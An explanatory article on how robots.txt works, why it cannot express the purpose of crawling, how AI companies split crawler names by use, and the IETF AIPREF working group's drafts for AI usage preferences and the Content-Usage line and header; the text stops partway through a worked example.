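# Successors to robots.txt: separating search, AI training and bulk download

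## How robots.txt works and why it cannot state a purpose

robots.txt is a plain text file in which the operator of a website lists the pages that crawlers may and may not fetch. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically and in quantity; search engines run the best-known ones. The file always has the same name and always sits at the top level of a site, so a crawler knows where to look before it fetches anything else. Nothing forces it to look, or to obey. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, the document that defines the format, write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and they advise anyone who needs to keep visitors out to use a real security measure.

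Martijn Koster came up with the idea for robots.txt in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his site, as Illyes recalls in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, and webmasters on a mailing list agreed on the rules that June. Search engines followed them by custom until September 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises internet protocols, published them as RFC 9309. According to *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026), the standard added rules on errors, caching and file size but left the 1994 rules unchanged.

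### How a crawler reads the file

A robots.txt file consists of groups of rules. Each group opens with one or more User-Agent lines, which identify crawlers by their product tokens, such as GPTBot. Allow and Disallow lines follow, each with the beginning of a path. For example, "Disallow: /drafts/" covers every address on the site whose path starts with /drafts/. In a path, an asterisk matches any run of characters, and a dollar sign marks the end of the address. A group whose User-Agent line has only an asterisk is the wildcard group, meant for crawlers that no other group names.

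To find out whether it may fetch a page, a crawler first looks for groups that carry its token, ignoring case. If there are several, it merges them. If there are none, it uses the wildcard group, and if the file has no wildcard group either, no rules apply. The crawler then compares the page's path with the group's rules and follows the longest one that matches. If an Allow and a Disallow rule match equally well, it follows the Allow rule. If no rule matches, the crawler may fetch the page.

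Take this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Disallow: /search

User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /search
Allow: /search/help

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

Three crawlers visit a website. Google runs Googlebot for its search engine, OpenAI runs GPTBot to collect training data, and Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes an archive of the web, runs CCBot.

| Page | Googlebot | GPTBot | CCBot |
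|---|---|---|---|
| /drafts/plan.html | may fetch | may not | may not |
| /search/help | may fetch | may not | may not |
| /press/launch.html | may fetch | may fetch | may fetch |

Googlebot follows only its own group. That group has no rule about /drafts/, so Googlebot may crawl the drafts, although the site owner probably thought the wildcard group closed them to everyone. Two of Googlebot's rules match /search/help, and the Allow rule wins because it is longer, at twelve characters against seven. GPTBot's "Disallow: /" matches every address on the site but is only one character long, so the longer Allow rule overrides it for the press pages. CCBot has no group of its own, so it follows the wildcard group, which closes the drafts and everything under /search, including the help page, and leaves the rest open.

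Some site owners misunderstand which rules apply to a crawler. TechWyse's *Googlebot's Robots.txt Rules Can Fail When One Line Takes Priority* describes a Reddit thread in which John Mueller of Google explained that where a Googlebot section exists, Googlebot "will only use that section". To disallow a page for all crawlers, an owner has to repeat the rule in every group.

A crawler may cache robots.txt but should not rely on the copy for more than 24 hours, so a change can take a day to reach every crawler. It must read at least the first 500 kibibytes (512,000 bytes) of the file. Google ignores anything beyond that, which limits how finely a very large site can sort its pages by listing them. If the server responds that the file does not exist, the crawler may access the whole site. If the server fails, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed, though after a long failure (30 days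 is the standard's example) it may proceed as if the file did not exist.

If a request for robots.txt returns any error code in the 400 range, including "forbidden", the standard treats the site as open to every crawler, just as it does when the file is missing. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, requested the robots.txt files of 600 startup websites in October 2026. Seven sites returned codes of the kind firewalls use to block visitors, so all seven count as open under the standard.

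A robots.txt file may also contain lines that the standard does not define. Crawlers may interpret or skip these lines; Koster and colleagues require only that they not interfere with how crawlers read the standard ones. The most common is Sitemap, which points to a list of the site's pages. Sites use another, Crawl-delay, to request a pause between fetches; Anthropic supports it, but Google ignores it. So anyone can add a new kind of line without breaking existing crawlers, but any crawler can ignore it.

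### Why one yes or no was enough

The standard has only two instructions, Allow and Disallow, and both concern fetching. The format cannot express what a crawler may do with a page after fetching it. This holds even for search, which site owners usually have in mind when they edit the file. Rijo cites Mueller's explanation that Google can list a page it is not allowed to fetch, because other sites link to it.

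A site owner may want different rules for different uses of a page. Search indexing lists the page in results and sends visitors to it through a link. AI training uses the page to change the learned parameters of a generative model. Grounding gives the page to a model while it answers someone's question. Some visitors want a copy of the whole site, which the owner might prefer to provide as one packaged file, a bulk download, rather than serve page by page. An owner could reasonably allow search, refuse training, allow grounding if the answer includes a link, and offer the packaged file to anyone who wants the whole site. robots.txt can only allow or disallow crawling, whatever the use.

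For a long time, the inability of robots.txt to state a purpose did little harm, because most of the important crawlers belonged to search engines, which sent visitors to sites in exchange for content. *Managing exposure of Web content to AI systems* (Hazaël-Massieux, 2024), a position paper from the staff of the web standards body W3C, attributes the simplicity of Allow and Disallow to this simple exchange. An owner who wanted visitors let the crawler in, and doing so amounted to agreeing to the use. Hardie, who ran NASA's webmaster working group in the 1990s, adds in *Crawlers, adversaries, and exclusions* (2024) that each side had an interest in the other's success. A site could also punish a badly behaved crawler by blocking its addresses or sending it junk data.

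Consent to search was also reversible, because a search engine controls its crawl data and can drop a page when the owner's rules change. Nobody can reliably remove a page from a trained model. Hazaël-Massieux concludes that admitting a training crawler carries higher stakes, and that treating silence as consent is a poor fit for training crawlers. Hardie puts more weight on visits, arguing that a generative model produces new text without bringing attention to the pages behind it, so the site gets nothing back for its content.

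### Purpose written into names

AI companies have worked around the missing field by giving each purpose a crawler name of its own. OpenAI published GPTBot, for training, in August 2023. It now also has OAI-SearchBot, which supplies the search features of ChatGPT, and ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when a user's question calls for one. OpenAI treats the GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot settings as independent of each other, so a site that wants to appear in ChatGPT's search results and stay out of the training data can write:

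```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

Under the standard, the last two lines mean only that one program should not fetch any page. The further meaning, that OpenAI should not train on the site's content, comes from OpenAI's documentation, which OpenAI can rewrite. On 9 December 2025 it took ChatGPT-User off the list of crawlers that site owners can manage through robots.txt, as PPC Land reported in *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI now warns that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because users start its requests. Sites that had disallowed ChatGPT-User could no longer rely on that rule, even though their files had not changed.

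Google went further in September 2023 with Google-Extended, a token that has no crawler. Google fetches pages as Googlebot regardless of the rules for Google-Extended, then consults those rules to decide what it may do with the pages. These rules govern use, but they are written in the syntax for naming a program. They cover both training future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini apps and in Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers, so a site cannot refuse one and permit the other.

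Google has clarified that the Google-Extended token affects neither inclusion in Google Search nor ranking, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation*. But in 2025 Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, testified in a Washington court that the opt-out applied only to DeepMind, the division that trains Gemini, and that the search team could still use the content for its own AI, according to The Decoder's *Google uses publisher content to train AI despite opt-outs*.

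Most large operators have since settled on a similar division. Mehri and colleagues sort the AI user-agent names they studied into search, user request and training. The table below follows that order and takes its names from Momentic's *AI user agents, bots and crawlers to watch*, a list that the marketing agency began in 2025 and last checked against the operators' documentation on 19 October 2026.

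| Operator | Training | Search | Fetching at a user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Google | Google-Extended (no crawler) | Googlebot | Google-Agent (no robots.txt token) |
| Meta | meta-externalagent | meta-webindexer | meta-externalfetcher |
| Amazon | Amazonbot | Amzn-SearchBot | Amzn-User |
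| Mistral | MistralAI-Training | MistralAI-Index | MistralAI-User |
| Apple | Applebot-Extended (no crawler) | Applebot | none listed |
| Perplexity | none listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |
| Microsoft | none listed | bingbot | none listed |

Much grounding relies on the fetchers in the right-hand column, which robots.txt constrains least. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Perplexity all reserve the right to ignore the file when a person has asked for the page, while Anthropic promises to follow it even then. The standard partly supports the other companies' position because it addresses automatic crawlers, and a program that fetches one page for one person is arguably not one.

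### Where naming crawlers breaks down

A rule for a named crawler helps only if the site owner knows the name. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a study of how sites and artists respond to AI crawling, listed 24 names that AI companies use. A year later, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) combined four catalogues and found 63. The two teams counted differently, which may explain part of the increase, but the owner of an ordinary website is unlikely to combine catalogues to find the names. Some names, such as ByteDance's Bytespider, have no documentation, and Brave says that its search crawler does not identify itself by a distinct name. Names also go out of use. For example, Anthropic's current page no longer mentions anthropic-ai or Claude-Web.

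The wildcard group is not a good solution. An owner could use it to block every crawler and then list the ones that may enter, but this would block new search engines as well as new training crawlers, along with any archives and researchers the owner did not think to list. Each listed crawler would also follow its own group instead of the wildcard group, so if the owner of the site in the first example adds a group for OAI-SearchBot containing "Allow: /", OAI-SearchBot may fetch the drafts. Operators differ in how they apply the wildcard group. Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot when a file does not name it, and Google's advertising crawler, AdsBot, ignores the wildcard group with the advertiser's permission.

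One crawler name can also cover several uses. Googlebot collects pages for both ordinary search results and AI Overviews, the generated summaries Google shows with them, and no token on Momentic's list separates the two. Amazonbot collects material to improve Amazon's products in general, which may include training its models. OpenAI uses separate names, but if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, the company may crawl it once and use the result for both purposes, so the owner cannot tell from the name in the server's log what a visit was for. Liu and colleagues add that a site cannot check an operator's claim that it keeps search data out of training.

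Many participants in a 2024 workshop on AI and crawling expected "collateral damage" to harmless uses such as search, because publishers who cannot refuse AI uses separately would block or paywall everything (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026, *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*).

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, collects pages into an archive that anyone can download, including AI companies. A site owner can block CCBot but cannot choose who downloads the archive. An owner who blocks CCBot to avoid AI training therefore also withholds pages from the research that Common Crawl exists to support. Blocking CCBot does not remove pages it has already collected. The New York Times and several Danish media organisations disallowed the crawler and then had to ask Common Crawl separately to remove their pages from past crawls, as Hingle and Knodel report in *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment* (2025).

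The same thing happens on a small scale whenever somebody reposts an article, because the rules stay behind in a file on the original site. OpenAI called robots.txt "an incomplete solution" for this reason in its paper for the workshop. Hardie points out that this weakens accountability, because if a model turns out to have learned from a page that its owner had closed, nobody can easily show whether the crawler broke the rule or found the text elsewhere. He argues that rights generally attach to a work, while robots.txt attaches rules to a place in a site's directories. I think this mismatch is the underlying cause of the problem with copies, but letting the owner name the use would be a simpler remedy for the other two problems, unknown names and mixed uses.

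### From a workshop to a working group

The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which does long-term planning alongside the IETF's engineering work, had called the workshop for 19 and 20 September 2024 in Washington. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft sent people, as did the BBC, the Financial Times, News Corporation and Wikimedia. The participants disagreed about whether opting out of AI was good, but soon agreed that the current system served nobody, because every publisher had to find out from every vendor how to opt out. One participant said that "robots.txt is broken and we broke it". They proposed that the IETF define a small common vocabulary of preferences, ways to attach those preferences to content, and a method for combining them when they conflict. They left enforcement, registries of works, crawler identification and audits for later.

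The IETF does such work in working groups, and on 7 January 2025 it approved the charter of one called AI Preferences (AIPREF), which Nottingham and Krishnan chair. In *IETF setting standards for AI preferences*, Krishnan and Nottingham (2025) explain that the group was formed because vendors use "a confusing array of non-standard signals", so publishers lose faith in them and block crawlers' IP addresses instead. The charter, on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, takes over the workshop's three tasks and excludes the same four subjects.

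The group writes its proposals as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that have an expiry date and are not standards. A draft that no working group has adopted is an individual draft, as are several of the proposals for robots.txt. AIPREF's two drafts, one for the vocabulary and one for attachment, were due in August 2025. The IETF later moved the date to August 2026, and both remain unfinished in early December 2026. At its early meetings, the group also put sites that state no preference, the most common case on the web, out of scope for the time being. Hingle and Knodel note that until somebody settles how to treat these sites, AI companies can interpret the lack of a stated preference however they choose.

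## Defining search, AI training and AI use

A site can't allow or refuse a use until someone has defined it. Paul Keller of Open Future, a European policy organisation, and Martin Thomson of Mozilla edit AIPREF's attempt at these definitions, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026). Version 08, from September 2026, defines three usage categories: AI training, AI use and search. It opens with a notice that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS of the Working Group either in whole or ...", and repeats the warning above the definitions.

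Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, reports that by early November the group had made progress on defining AI training, had provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search after a more heated argument, and still disagreed about AI use. The shared opt-out that four AI companies promised in October uses the group's definition of AI training.

### The exact conditions

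Two of the three categories depend on what counts as a generative AI model. Keller and Thomson define it as a model that someone uses to generate synthetic content or makes available to others for that purpose. They exclude models used for classification, ranking or scoring, even if those models also output reasons for their results.

AI training (label train-ai) is "using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model". An asset is any digital file or stream of data, such as a web page or a photograph. Training a model that does only non-generative work falls outside the category, even if the model could generate text.

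AI use (label ai-use) means giving an asset to a generative AI model as input when the user has not directly provided it. Grounding is one example. Uploading a file to a chatbot is not AI use, because the user supplies the file. Anything that counts as AI training is not also AI use.

Under the search definition, an application's primary purpose must be to select assets and direct users to their locations. Each result must link to the location from which the application retrieved the asset, and any excerpt must help users judge whether the result is relevant. Translating, transcribing or reading aloud a title or excerpt still counts as search, but generating a summary does not.

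Allowing search also allows the processing behind the results. That includes training AI models on the page and running them, provided that the models and their outputs serve only the search application, under the same conditions on links and excerpts. Search then overrides the other two categories. Take a publisher who states:

```
search=y, train-ai=n
```

A search company may still train a model, even a generative one, on the publisher's pages to rank its search results. It may not train a general chatbot model on them or use the ranking model in a chatbot. The statement does not specify whether grounding is allowed.

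### What silence means

A statement can cover all, some or none of the three categories. The recipient interprets each category as allowed, disallowed or unknown. A category is unknown if the statement leaves it out or if the site has made no statement.

Keller and Thomson do not tell the recipient what to do with an unknown. They mention that it could assign a default value but do not recommend one. When the group asked for final comments on an earlier version in September 2025, Eric Rescorla found this strange. He asked how "unknown" differs from "allowed", since a program must eventually either use a piece of data or not (quoted in Nottingham, 2025, *Re: WG Last Call*).

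The draft's editors once used "no preference" alongside "unknown" for uses a publisher had not addressed. Needham (2025), writing for the BBC in *Re: WG Last Call*, objected that readers could take "no preference" to mean that the publisher does not mind. The editors have since changed the wording to "unknown", so an AI company can no longer cite the phrase as consent. Each company still picks its own default, however, so if a site has stated only "search=y", its pages may end up in one company's training data and not in another's.

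The override produces a less obvious gap. Suppose a publisher states only "train-ai=n, ai-use=n", hoping to keep its pages away from generative models altogether. A search engine that feeds those pages to a generative model to rank them is doing search, so on the plain wording only the search preference applies, and that is unknown because the publisher didn't state one. To refuse this use too, the publisher has to refuse search.

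### How the list changed

The vocabulary has gone through at least three designs. The table gives the categories at each stage.

| Date | Draft | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Thomson's individual draft | tdm, ai, genai, search |
| July 2025 | Version 02 | all, train-ai, train-genai, ai-use, search |
| September 2025 | Version 03 | bots, train-ai, train-genai, search |
| Autumn 2025 | Version 04 | automated processing, foundation model production, AI output, search |
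| December 2025 | Version 05 | foundation model production, search |
| April 2026 | Version 06 | train-ai, search |
| August 2026 | Version 07 | train-ai, search |
| September 2026 | Version 08 | train-ai, ai-use, search |

Thomson (2025), in *Short Usage Preference Strings for Automated Processing*, proposed four nested labels. The widest, tdm (text and data mining), covered any automated extraction of information from content. It contained search and ai, and ai contained genai. The most specific label took precedence, so a site could write "tdm=n,search=y" to refuse everything except search. The ai label covered both training a model and using the trained model, so a site could not accept one and refuse the other.

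The working group kept the nesting, split training from use, and kept a category for all automated processing. In a meeting that June, Krishnan argued that this category lets a site refuse everything and then allow only the uses it understands, according to the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2025). Keller wanted the category to match text and data mining in EU copyright law.

The AI use category caused more trouble. In version 02, Keller and Thomson defined it as using assets as input to any trained AI or machine-learning model. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025), which is partly an editor's account because Keller belongs to the organisation, describes a two-day meeting in London where supporters and opponents of the category could not reconcile their positions. Supporters said publishers wanted to control exactly these uses and expected to build businesses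 on them. Opponents said the category was so broad that it could interfere with copyright exceptions and accessibility law, especially if regulators later made the preferences binding. On 8 August the chairs told the editors to remove the category because it was "difficult to see a path to consensus in the foreseeable future".

Open Future agreed that there was no consensus. It warned that without a way to refuse grounding specifically, publishers would probably refuse all automated processing and allow only search, though the vocabulary was meant to encourage targeted refusals.

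### The failed last call

On 5 September 2025, the chairs issued a two-week last call for version 03, a step a working group takes when it thinks a document may be ready. By then, Keller and Thomson had renamed the catch-all category from "all" to "bots" and removed the AI use category, but had changed little else.

Rescorla objected to the design itself, arguing that the categories were based on how current models happen to work and would become outdated. He imagined a company that collects the usual mass of web pages, trains its model on only a small part, and has the model look up the rest whenever it writes an answer. For a site, nothing would have changed, because the company would still be using the site's content to generate new content. But under version 03, a refusal of training would not apply to most of that content, because it would never count as training data.

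He suggested sorting uses by their output. Indexing, which directs a person to a page, is at one end of the range, and substitution, in which the service produces something that replaces the page, is at the other. Summaries and original work such as computer code fall in between. He also pointed out that a crawler needs automated processing even to find the links on a page, so refusing automated processing would amount to an ordinary Disallow rule.

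Nottingham turned these comments into eight entries on the group's issue list. The last call failed. According to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated account that the group does not treat as authoritative, participants acknowledged in November that they were "back to square one".

Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026) describes how a small team redefined the categories around what users see. "AI output" covered any use of a page in an AI-based system to generate what its clients receive, with search as a special case limited to links and verbatim excerpts. A search company's representative then confirmed a problem others had raised, that traditional search, as companies now run it, needs to train models on the pages in its index. A site that allowed search but refused training would therefore have refused something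 search needs.

Version 08 still includes the team's answer, which is that permission for search also covers the training that search requires. The participants could not agree on a name for the category because people mean different things by "search", and for a while they called it "Lederhosen".

The AI output category lasted only a few weeks. At the November meeting, participants found it confusing to treat search as a kind of AI output, and could not say where the duty to respect a preference ends when one AI agent passes content to another. The catch-all category was also dropped, after objections that it would cover screen readers and uses nobody had thought of yet. Hardie proposed a separate, parallel preference for unknown uses, but Thomson replied that a use unknown to the site would also be unknown to the company reading the preference. Version 05 kept only search and the production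 of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

### Settling on "generative"

The editors had replaced "AI training" and "generative AI training" with "foundation model" because they thought it was better defined, but it was still not defined well enough. The IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026) records that participants objected in March to any size threshold because researchers keep making small models more capable. They also disagreed about where producing a model ends and fine-tuning it begins. In April the group dropped the word "large" and returned to "AI training".

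The working group also had to decide whether to cover all AI models or only generative ones. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) report that attendees strongly preferred the broader option. Some worried that the narrower option would allow a "bait-and-switch", in which a developer trains a model for a harmless purpose and later uses it to generate content. Others feared that a broad definition would also cover spam filters and tools that detect child abuse images.

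The drafts then moved towards the narrower option. Keller and Thomson's version 06 covered any model that "can generate content", which would have included a spam filter built on a language model, because the language model could write text if prompted. Version 07 covered only models that people actually use to generate content, and version 08 spells out the exception for classifiers. According to EDRLab, which works on publishing technology, the group had found both "foundation" and "generative" impossible to scope, so this choice may not last either.

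The AI use category returned because publishers insisted on it. At the April meeting they cited data showing that crawling for grounding was replacing search traffic, and complained about "Frankenstein recipes" and wrong itineraries under their names. The group asked several participants to write a proposal. Version 07, published a week before the next in-person meeting, still had two categories. Version 08, published a few weeks after that meeting, restored AI use as a third and added the rule that search overrides the others. Without that rule, a refusal of AI use would also apply to any search engine that ranks pages with a generative model.

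### Ten uses, sorted

The table applies version 08 to ten things a company or person might do with a web page. "Settled" means the wording gives a clear answer, although the group could still change the wording.

| Use | Category | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Search result with a link and a snippet | Search | Settled |
| Ranking model trained on the page and used only for search | Search | Settled |
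| AI summary above the search results | AI use | Settled |
| Chatbot looks the page up to answer a question | AI use | Settled |
| User pastes the page's URL into a chatbot | AI use or none | Open (issue 249) |
| Fine-tuning a generative model on the page | AI training | Settled, except for some methods |
| Spam classifier trained on the page | None | Settled, unless its purpose changes |
| Archive keeps a copy | None | Settled |
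| Page included in a published dataset | None for publishing it; AI training for those who train generative models on it | Open whether the preference travels |
| Translation of a snippet | Search | Settled |

The chatbot row covers two steps. The company usually indexes the page first, often with a small, non-generative model that converts text into numbers for comparison. When somebody later asks a question, the company's software retrieves the page and passes it to a generative model. Only this second step is AI use. A company can therefore index every page of a site that has refused AI use, and needs to check the site's preference only before passing a page to the generative model.

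Whether using a page from a pasted URL counts as AI use depends on the meaning of "directly". Keller and Thomson note that the outcome of issue 249 will determine whether a user who supplies a link has "directly provided" the page. If so, a chatbot that fetches the page is outside the category, just as it would be if the user had uploaded a copy. One participant in the April meeting worried that people would paste URLs to get around a site's controls. This concern has some force, because robots.txt constrains programs that fetch pages at a user's request the least, and a site could have no control over either the fetch or the use. But asking a chatbot to explain a page is similar to reading it with a translation tool, and few people think a publisher should control that.

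Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it is AI training. One method, LoRA, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Participants at the April meeting wanted an explanatory note making clear that this counts as AI training, and wanted to avoid the word "parameters" because it might create loopholes. Version 08 has no such note, and its definition depends on "learned parameters", so a developer might argue that LoRA modifies none. The better reading is probably that the combined model's parameters have changed, but a short note would settle the question.

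Classifiers raise two problems. If a developer trains a spam filter on a site's pages and later releases the model as a text generator, it is unclear under the definition whether the earlier training retroactively counts as AI training. This is the bait-and-switch that participants described in April. The second problem is inconsistent wording. The exception in the AI training category covers models that do "exclusively" non-generative work, but the definition of a generative AI model excludes models used for classification without requiring that to be their only use. Read literally, the definition would exclude a chatbot's model once somebody also used it to sort email, which the editors clearly do not intend.

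No category covers publishing a dataset, so a site's preference applies only to those who later train on the dataset, and they can follow the preference only if they know about it. In March, participants discussed how preferences might accompany content to later users, and Thomson agreed to open an issue. Version 08 has no passage on this for datasets, but it has one for models, under which complying with a training preference would include passing on the relevant preferences when distributing the trained model. Whether that passage stays will be decided in issue 245.

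### What publishers wanted

Needham's comments are a useful test because he wrote them for a large publisher that wanted the vocabulary to work. He asked the group to narrow or remove automated processing, add a category for grounding, tighten search, replace "no preference" with "unknown", and delete a list of cases in which somebody might ignore a preference. Version 08 makes all five changes, at least in its wording. Needham also cited BBC research showing that AI answers can introduce errors and biases absent from the original reports.

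The main weakness is in the definition of search, which may cover some generated answers. Needham feared that a search company could pass off a generated answer with links as a way of directing users to pages. Version 08 rules out summaries but does not limit search results to links and excerpts, because participants at the April meeting found the phrase "only excerpts" too strict for ordinary page design. Suppose a search engine uses a museum's page to write "Yes, it opens at nine on Sundays", with a link. The sentence is not an excerpt, and it is debatable whether it is a summary. If it is neither, it could count as search, and search overrides a refusal of AI use. The same uncertainty affects snippets that a model rewrites, because participants at the April meeting voted 75% to 25% to drop the requirement that excerpts be verbatim, mainly to allow translation and text-to-speech. Adding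 "or answers" after "summaries" would close most of this gap.

*Vocabulary For Expressing AI Substitutive Usage* (Silver, 2025) proposes a category named for the harm it addresses. Silver, who works for the media company Advance, proposed it during the last call, when the draft had nothing on grounding. "AI Substitutive Use" would cover giving an asset to a trained model where the output "incorporates, summarizes, aggregates or reproduces" the asset, including its style. A person who summarises something they have lawfully acquired would be exempt. Silver argues that if summaries take away readers, publishers will lose income and put their work behind paywalls, eventually leaving AI companies with less good material to build on.

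Silver's category depends on the output, whereas AI use depends only on the input. That makes AI use easier to apply, since a company knows which pages it gave the model but may have to argue about whether an answer "aggregates" them. AI use is also broader, because it covers a model consulting a page only to check a date, even if nothing from the page appears in the answer. Silver's category probably excludes this.

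Neither definition fully covers the publishers' complaint. Silver wanted to stop models from producing work in a creator's style, but a model can learn a style in training and reproduce it years later without being given the original. Only a refusal of AI training addresses that. Rescorla noted that, well before generative AI, search engines were displaying boxes of facts that replaced a visit to the source site. AI use does not apply if ordinary code extracts the facts, because no generative model is involved. Hardie and Victoria Noble objected to the whole line of argument in November, saying that legislators, not a technical standards body, should weigh substitution against the interests of users.

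### What search and AI companies feared

The strongest objection to the 2025 version of AI use was that, wherever AI was involved, it would result in "giving site owners fine-grained control over any interaction with their sites", as a participant put it. Version 08 is narrower. It covers only generative models, excludes whatever the user directly provides, and gives search precedence. It no longer covers spell-checkers, recommendation systems or ranking models.

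In one respect, though, version 08 is broader than the Zürich compromise. The compromise's "AI output" category applied only when a system presented something to its clients, which addressed AI developers' worries about purely internal uses. Version 08's "AI use" category has no such limit, so it applies even when a company's analysts run a collection of web pages through a language model and never publish the result. Publishers lose few visits to internal uses like this, so the case for covering them is weak. The group could restore the limit and still cover the uses publishers care about.

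The companies' other objection concerns search. A participant in the March meeting said that all search now uses AI, and that "classic" and "AI" search differ only in their output. The override addresses this as far as a definition can, by letting a search engine use any model to produce its results. But a model trained on pages whose owners allow only search must be used only for search. The same participant doubted that companies would maintain two technologies to comply, and expected them to stop indexing content that they could not use with the technology they preferred.

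Publishers also fear that opting out of training would mean dropping out of search results, a concern mentioned in the IETF's minutes for a later session in March. The definitions cannot resolve this, because they describe what a site prefers and leave search companies free to exclude it. But the "exclusively" condition makes it clear that the exclusion is the company's choice. A company that drops a site for refusing AI training can no longer say that search needed the training, because the site had already allowed whatever search needs.

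### What open-access advocates feared

Lila Bailey, Meredith Jacob and Victoria Noble argued on behalf of readers, researchers and people with disabilities. Bailey cited the Marrakesh Treaty as evidence that societies do not want rightholders to block accessible formats. Under the treaty, countries allow accessible copies of books without the copyright holder's permission. Jacob added that most people with disabilities rely on general commercial tools. If the companies behind those tools followed preferences strictly, they would unintentionally cut off these users.

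The group first tried to protect such uses with a list. Version 03 named research, preservation, education and accessibility among the priorities that could justify ignoring a preference, and gave the example of a heritage organisation that processes historical web collections. The BBC wanted the examples removed, and Rescorla wanted the whole passage removed, arguing that readers would assume any reason missing from the list was less valid. In April some participants still defended a list, saying that risk-averse libraries and universities need the reassurance. Version 08 has no list, and its editors state only that they do not consider which purposes might justify following or ignoring a preference.

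Removing the catch-all has helped archives more than the list could. Under version 03, a site could refuse automated processing, and an archive would have had to claim an exception. Under version 08, a site cannot use this vocabulary to refuse archiving or a statistical study of a million pages. It can still keep its pages out of an archive's search index by refusing search, but that refusal would also apply to ordinary search engines.

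Universities and blind readers are worse off. A university that trains a generative model on web pages is doing AI training, just as a company would be, and can no longer point to the sentence that gave research as a possible reason to go ahead. For blind readers, much again depends on issue 249, and on whether a reader has "directly provided" a page when a browser tool sends the open page to a generative model that describes its photographs. If so, the reader is protected. If not, a publisher who refuses AI use to stop chatbots from replacing its articles will also have refused the description of its photographs, and the only remedy would be for the tool's maker to ignore the preference.

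## Attaching a preference to a page

A publisher that chooses "train-ai=n" still has to communicate that preference to whoever fetches its pages. AIPREF covers this in a second document because its charter calls for a vocabulary that works regardless of how people attach it. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) defines a new line in robots.txt and a new header in the server's response, either of which can carry the preference. Illyes works at Google and Thomson at Mozilla. Version 05 of their draft came out on 19 August 2026.

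### The line and the header

The robots.txt line starts with "Content-Usage:". The owner can then write a path, which must begin with a slash, followed by a space. The statement comes last and consists of comma-separated category labels, each followed by =y to allow the use or =n to disallow it. A line without a path applies to the whole site.

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
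Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y, search=y
```

This site's owner allows both AI training and search on its press pages and refuses training on everything else. Crawlers ignore anything after a hash sign, and owners must write a space in a path as %20.

Older crawlers can skip the new line. Participants at the group's June 2025 meeting called compatibility with existing robots.txt files an important design consideration, according to the IETF's minutes. The opt-out that four AI companies promised in October goes further by adding no new line.

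The header works one response at a time. Before a server sends a page, it sends a few lines of metadata called headers. A site that refuses AI training on a photograph could serve it like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: image/jpeg
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The header has no path because, as Illyes and Thomson stress, the statement applies only to the content that comes with it, not to the address. A site that serves French and English text at the same address can therefore attach a different statement to each. The header works with any type of file, including a bulk download. A program can also send the header when it uploads a file. The server could then store the preference and send it whenever somebody requests the file, but only if its operator updates the software to do so.

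An owner can edit robots.txt in a minute, while sending headers usually means changing the server's configuration. But a header also reaches programs that never read robots.txt, such as the fetchers that several AI companies run at users' request. In October 2025 Lila Bailey of the Internet Archive wrote on the mailing list that robots.txt was the only way of attaching preferences that the group knew for sure people would use. The reply was that the charter and the draft also cover the header.

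Illyes and Thomson leave other channels, such as email, to future work. Some participants have started that work. The IETF lists a February 2026 individual draft on real-time protocols, and in October someone announced two drafts about email on its *ai-control* mailing list.

### From fetching to use

Allow and Disallow lines set out which pages a crawler may fetch. Content-Usage lines set out what its operator may do with those pages afterwards. IPTC's *The IETF AI Preferences Design Team workshop* describes the same division between how content is collected and how it is used. (IPTC is the news industry's technical standards body.)

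A site could write both "Disallow: /" and "Content-Usage: train-ai=y". People at the June 2025 meeting raised this combination and said that many site owners take a crawler's visit to mean AI training. Under the draft, permitting AI training does not permit crawlers to fetch a disallowed page. In April 2026 the group confirmed that access and use are separate and closed its issue on the subject, according to the IETF's minutes.

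To find the preference for a page, a crawler and its operator go through six steps:

1. Pick the group that applies to the crawler, as for fetching.
2. Check the Allow and Disallow lines. If the crawler may not fetch the page, the process ends, and the page has no preference.
3. Find the Content-Usage line in the group with the longest path that matches the page. A line without a path matches every page, but any line with a matching path beats it.
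4. Parse the statement on that line into labels and values.
5. Give each usage category a value: allowed for y, disallowed for n, and unknown for anything else, including a missing label.
6. Combine the result with statements from other sources, such as the header, one category at a time. If any source disallows the use, the answer is disallowed. Otherwise, if any source allows it, the answer is allowed. If no source mentions it, the answer is unknown.

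The order of the lines within a group does not matter. If two Content-Usage lines have the same path and contradict each other, the crawler treats them as separate statements and combines them as in step 6, so the "no" wins. Fetching works the opposite way, because Allow beats a Disallow with an equally long path.

Take this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /staff/
Content-Usage: search=y, train-ai=n, ai-use=n
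Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y

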